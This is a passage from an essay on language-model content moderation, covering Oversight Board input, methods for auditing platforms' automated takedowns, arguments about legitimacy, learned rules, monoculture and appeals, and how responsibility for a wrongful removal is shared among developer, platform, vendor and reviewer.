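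- how well they handle less widely supported languages, images, video and audio;
- what to tell users, and how appeals should work;
- how to test and audit the systems.

The Board will also draw on its confidential access to Meta's new system. If it concludes that the system works well in, say, Bengali, others may not be able to check the evidence.

Some of the comments will conflict. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that combats online antisemitism, warned the Board mainly about harmful posts that models could miss, such as those that use a juice box emoji as a coded reference to Jews. It also wants equal enforcement against accounts with large followings. The youth worker would have asked the Board to look at wrongful removals. These could increase if the Board recommends that models flag more possible coded language, so it needs Meta's rates of both missed harmful posts and wrongful removals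 to judge the trade-off.

Meta funds the Board, although Reuters' *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (2024) describes it as operating independently. Ahmad (2025) writes that the money is in an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back over an unwelcome report. He adds that the money covers operations only through 2027, and that the Board never gets as much access or influence as it would like. Meta can reject the Board's recommendations, and other companies have even less reason to follow them. The Board had not published its report by early December 2026.

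### What an outside auditor could test

An auditor with access to a platform's records could start by replaying decisions. The auditor, not the platform, would draw a random sample of posts from the log and run each one several times through the same model with the stored prompt, to see how often the verdict depends on chance.

If the auditor used only the stored prompt, the model would repeat the wrongful removal of the woman's post, so the auditor should run each post a second time with the policy in force on the day of the decision. If many verdicts change, the prompt was probably out of date or incomplete.

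Neither run shows whether the verdicts are right, so specialists also have to judge the sampled posts without seeing the model's decisions. If about 4% of removals are wrong, the auditor needs nearly 1,500 removals to measure that error rate to within one percentage point, and about 35,000 to measure it separately in each of the 24 official EU languages. Measuring recall requires a further sample of posts that stayed up.

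Some of the records needed for such a test may already exist. Meta describes running a new tool without letting it act, logging what it would have done, and having people assess the results before launch. An auditor could ask for these logs, check a sample of the assessments, and compare the error rate before launch with the rate six months later. The comparison would also show whether a model that did well in testing got worse once people learned how to evade it.

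*Matched test posts* can reveal unequal treatment. The auditor writes pairs of posts that differ in one respect, such as their dialect or the religious group they mention, and compares the verdicts. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, the platform removes only the dialect version in 60 and only the standard-language version in 30. If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven among those 90 pairs would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tests.

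The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested chatbots from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI on criticism of different governments, and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The study examined what the models write, but an auditor could adapt it to moderation by submitting the same criticism of different governments for review.

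Outsiders can send matched posts to a live platform without its help, but the test accounts may break the platform's rules, and real people might see the abusive posts. New accounts with no followers may also get different verdicts from established ones if the prompt includes account details. A private copy of the moderation system avoids these problems, provided the auditor can confirm that it uses the same model and prompt as the live one.

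The remaining test is to compare the log with what the platform told its users and the public. The auditor can check users' notices against the log, and can also start from the log and look for users who never received a notice, or for notices that say "our team has reviewed your post" when no person saw it.

Auditors could begin with discrepancies in the platforms' public data. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no statements of reasons in the EU database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because it made them on the day the content appeared. An auditor with access to the internal logs could check a few hundred of these decisions to find out whether a person made them.

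## Who should answer for a model's takedown

An audit can show that a platform wrongly removed a post without settling who should answer for the mistake. In the autumn of 2026, the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Nobody can question a system error or hold it accountable for the restriction it causes, but people at Meta chose the systems, gave them rules and let them act.

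### Accuracy and legitimacy

Most research on language models as moderators measures how often they are right. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy should not be the main standard, because some posts have no agreed right answer. Huang notes that at least one US Supreme Court judge dissented in 26 of the 43 free speech cases the Court decided over twenty years. The Court mostly takes contested cases, so its dissent rate is weak evidence of how many posts are hard to judge, and Huang agrees that the large majority are easy.

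Huang prefers to judge moderation by its legitimacy, meaning that a private company can justify its power over online speech and that people recognise that power. In easy cases this requires correct, fast and open decisions, and in hard cases it requires good reasons and a chance for users to take part. A case can be hard because the post's context is unclear. An American may read "William is such a Cheesehead" as a friendly word for a Green Bay Packers football fan, while a Dutch reader may take it as a slur from the Second World War. A case can also be hard because a rule is vague, conflicts with another rule, or is worded in a way that defeats its purpose. When Facebook removed the Vietnam War photograph "Napalm Girl", its ban on child nudity clashed with the picture's historical importance.

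In Huang's proposed workflow, older classifiers handle clear categories such as copyright violations. Language models screen the rest for hard cases, give reviewers background information, draft explanations and discuss decisions with users who contest them. People decide the hard cases, and experts take the most important ones. Huang keeps language models away from most easy posts partly because they are slow and expensive, but that objection is weaker now that Jev has classified a thousand short texts for about 3 cents.

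The sorting is a more serious difficulty, because no person looks at a case that the software classes as easy unless the user appeals. Huang suggests sorting mainly by the model's confidence, but acknowledges that models tend to be overconfident. The model that removed the woman's post about the man on the bus had a confidence of 0.94, so this filter would probably have classed a wrongful removal as easy.

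Huang cites evidence that models can explain a difficult verdict well once a person has supplied it, but a model may defend a wrong verdict just as well. Huang doesn't count misleading explanations as justification, so the platform still has to find out which verdicts were wrong.

Accuracy also matters for fairness. In Huang's example, a system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if most of its errors fell on LGBTQ people or racial minorities. Someone would have to count the errors for each group to notice this. A moderation system therefore has to be accurate as well as legitimate.

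### Written rules and learned ones

Meta promised in March 2026 that its Community Standards would stay the same under its new systems: "The only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies." *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a platform can change how it enforces its rules without changing them.

Keydar and colleagues start from a distinction in legal theory. A *rule* settles in advance what is forbidden, like a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. A *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves much of the decision to whoever enforces it. Facebook's hate speech policy has become more like a set of rules. It grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024, with definitions, examples and exceptions, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300. Keydar and colleagues argue that enforcement has moved the other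 way. A list of banned words works like a rule, whereas a language model weighs context, much as a judge does when applying a standard. The model therefore judges posts by something looser than the detailed rules users read.

Keydar and colleagues don't think the model truly applies a standard either. A judge weighs competing values, while a model combines a huge number of patterns learned in training. Each pattern works like a tiny rule, and nobody can tell which of them produced a verdict. They call this "rules by the millions".

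As an illustration, Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim that Jews own nearly every major American television channel and advertising medium. Gemini called the claim hate speech when it stood alone and when the text attributed it to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, but not when the text attributed it to the New York Times. They conclude that the model responds reliably to relevant context and ignores irrelevant changes.

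The three verdicts in the article are too few to establish that. They do show that a model can apply a criterion that users won't find in the rule, since the definition didn't mention sources. The criterion isn't obviously a good one, because anyone could get the claim past the model by inventing a newspaper report, while someone who quotes Bannon to criticise him might have their post removed.

Models and human moderators are both opaque. No one can inspect a human moderator's learned associations either, and the moderator may be unaware of them. A model is easier to examine in one respect, because a platform can change the source of a quotation a thousand times and record each verdict.

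The model's discretion also depends partly on how detailed the platform makes its rules, as the Bluesky experiment showed. Keydar and colleagues accept that very restrictive training could make a model follow rules literally, but it would then lose much of the sensitivity to context that makes it useful.

### Who may set the rule

Models often follow their trained habits when these conflict with the platform's published policy, but the policy should take precedence. Users can read it before they post, and outsiders can criticise it and ask the platform to defend it. They can't do any of this with a habit the model picked up in training, which even its developer may not know about.

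The woman's case is a problem for this view. Version 6 of the policy, which the model followed, had no exception for people who quote a slur to report abuse. A model inclined to spare victims might have ignored the policy and left her post up. But the platform can't accept only the good departures from its rules, because it learns about them afterwards, if at all. It would do better to have the model flag the conflict, so that a person can decide the case and correct the rule.

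A model can also influence the rules it enforces. Neumann and colleagues warn that volunteer moderators may reword their community's guidelines to suit what a model can apply. Regulators could make a similar mistake if they judged a system by reading its prompt, because a prompt that looks fair to a lawyer can still produce unfair verdicts. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), judging systems this way "risks regulating what is legible rather than what is operational".

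Some rules are flexible on purpose. Meta lets people share slurs to condemn or report them, but its policy, as quoted by Keydar and colleagues, also says "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." The word "may" leaves the choice to whoever enforces the rule. This discretion can be useful, because no list can anticipate every code word or every harmless use of a slur, but it can also hide arbitrary decisions, because the text would support either outcome. At Reddit, the auditing model classified 18.3% of a random sample of decisions as ones where the rules would support either outcome.

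Flexibility in judging posts mostly protects the platform if the platform can't name the considerations behind its decisions. When a judge spares a speaker who quoted a slur to report an assault, the judge gives that reason, and the next speaker can appeal to it. A model's verdict doesn't bind the next one, so another user may get the opposite result. A platform could come closer to the judge's practice by publishing the considerations it wants the model to weigh, such as whether the author was the target of the slur, and by testing that other details don't change the verdict.

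### The case against delegation

Civil society groups are particularly concerned about who suffers from moderation errors. York and McSherry (2026) raise this concern in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They cite leaked Meta documents, according to which the company's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. That software is more than five years old, so the figure is poor evidence about today's language models. But five years later, researchers in the region reported that excessive removals continued and that remedies had nearly vanished.

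People's choices caused some of this inequality. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) summarises a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, where Marwa Fatafta of the rights group Access Now said that a classifier existed for hate speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. She also said that Meta had lowered its confidence threshold for Arabic content from 85% to 25% in times of crisis. A more capable model might have made up for the missing classifier, but not for such a low threshold.

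The other main complaint is about appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people whose accounts Meta deleted by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Meta says that people make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account. Both could be true if many users never get past the automated steps. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how many of these appeals reach a person. York and McSherry want human moderators to decide all appeals, and they want software to help moderators rather than replace them.

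*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) adds a concern about the few companies that build the largest models. Most platforms adapt one of these models instead of developing their own, so a bias from its training can spread to every platform that uses it. Wisniak calls this "algorithmic monoculture". For example, if five platforms use separate systems that each have a one-in-ten chance of removing a certain harmless post, and their errors are independent, all five will remove it in only one case out of 100,000. If they use the same model in the same way, all five will remove it in one case out of ten, and its author won't be able to keep it up on any of them.

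Real platforms fall between these extremes because their policies, prompts and thresholds differ. Even two models from one developer can disagree considerably, as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol did on hate speech. The danger is greatest where most models make the same mistake, such as treating counterspeech as abuse. Wisniak recommends that platforms use several models and mentions small ones such as CoPE as a way to depend less on the dominant companies.

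Governments might also find models a convenient way to influence moderation. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) summarises a discussion among its members, who include companies, rights groups, investors and academics. It describes how a government could press a platform to build official expectations into its moderation tools, but gives no example of this happening. A new line in a prompt would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a public order to remove a post.

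### The case for models

Human review is a weak baseline in many places. A platform may have few or no reviewers who read Slovak, so a model that does worse in Slovak than in English can still improve on human review. The wider language coverage that Meta claims could therefore matter.

Meta also expects more consistent decisions. Thousands of reviewers will interpret a rule in slightly different ways, whereas a platform can give one model the same text every time. But using the same text also spreads mistakes, as the outdated prompt did, though shared mistakes are easier to trace and correct than ones scattered among reviewers. Wrongful removals more than doubled for a very brief period in late 2025, which Meta attributes to a bug.

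Models can also write fuller reasons for a takedown than a hurried reviewer can, but this helps users only if the reasons are correct. According to the Global Network Initiative, platforms' safety teams are expanding their use of language models, which can now help draft notices, manage appeals and shape policy.

The EFF considers relief for human moderators the main benefit of automation. The work is often badly paid and can do them lasting harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Keydar and colleagues cite the settlement as one of the pressures towards automation. But the EFF notes that people who train the models face similar conditions. Wisniak doubts that concern for workers is the real motive, because platforms that cared would hire more moderators and treat them better.

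Even if a platform uses a model to save money, reviewers benefit from no longer having to watch graphic violence, provided they still have jobs. This is a reason to use models on disturbing material, much of which is easy to classify, but not to let a model judge whether a caption about blue tablets is a warning or an offer.

### One removal and four parties

Suppose the platform in the blue tablets case rents its model from a developer and pays a vendor to check the verdicts. The platform sends the model only the photograph and the caption. The model outputs "remove", and one of the vendor's reviewers, who has twenty seconds per post, confirms it.

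| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That its model often mistakes warnings for offers; nothing about this post | Training, built-in instructions, updates | Error rates on warnings; every change to the model |
| Platform | The rule, the account's history, the results of past appeals | The prompt, the choice of suppliers, the power to delete | The full prompt, what it left out, who approved the system and why |
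| Vendor | How rarely its reviewers overruled the model | Training, staffing, quotas | Time spent per post; share of verdicts overruled |
| Reviewer | The photograph, the caption and the model's verdict | The final click | What they looked at; any doubt about the post's purpose |

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes accountability in such systems as diffuse, because failures are hard to trace across components. When a model takes down a post, every party can truthfully point to another. The developer never saw the post, the platform relied on a human check, the vendor fulfilled its contract, and the reviewer trusted the model.

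The platform has the weakest excuse. It chose the model, agreed to the vendor's terms and left out the account history that would probably have saved the post. It could have changed what each of the others did, while they had little power over its choices. It should answer to the youth worker for the whole removal and settle separately with its suppliers who bears the cost. EU law supports this view by requiring the platform to give reasons and handle complaints.

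The developer should answer for what it told the platform. It shares the blame if it knew about the model's weakness and didn't disclose it, but if it published the error rates, the platform was warned. Wisniak advises platforms to negotiate contracts that include performance standards, audit rights and clear liability. The vendor should answer for a quota that made proper review impossible, unless the platform imposed it.

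The reviewer had the last chance to stop the removal, but the least information and almost no time. Treating the reviewer as the decision-maker would blame the person least able to prevent the mistake. The reviewer would deserve more of the blame if the record showed that they had opened the profile, read a month of posts about overdoses and confirmed the removal anyway.

The woman's removal is simpler. No vendor or reviewer took part, and the outdated prompt was the platform's own mistake.

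### When "the model decided"

Neumann and colleagues argue that language models should only assist people in moderation, because the models can't take responsibility for their output. The premise is sound. A model can generate an apology, but it can't compensate anyone or face a penalty, so it can't be the accountable actor in Bovens's sense.

A company can answer for a machine's decisions without having a person approve each one. Platforms already delete exact copies of known illegal images this way. Requiring approval for every removal may also lead to more reviewers clicking "approve" within twenty seconds, which puts a name in the record but adds little judgement. A human decision on appeal is more useful, because by then the user has had a chance to explain the post.

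"The model decided" can truthfully answer a user who asks whether a person looked at the post, but it doesn't explain why the platform removed it or who will put things right. Keydar and colleagues recount that in one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, Facebook considered it irrelevant whether software or a person had removed the content, and wanted the Board to look only at the outcome. But the outcome of one case doesn't show whether the same fault affected anyone else.

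An adequate answer to the woman might read: "We changed our policy on September 1 but left the old version in the model's instructions. We have corrected this and restored your post, and we are checking every other post we removed under the old text." An auditor could check each statement against the platform's records.
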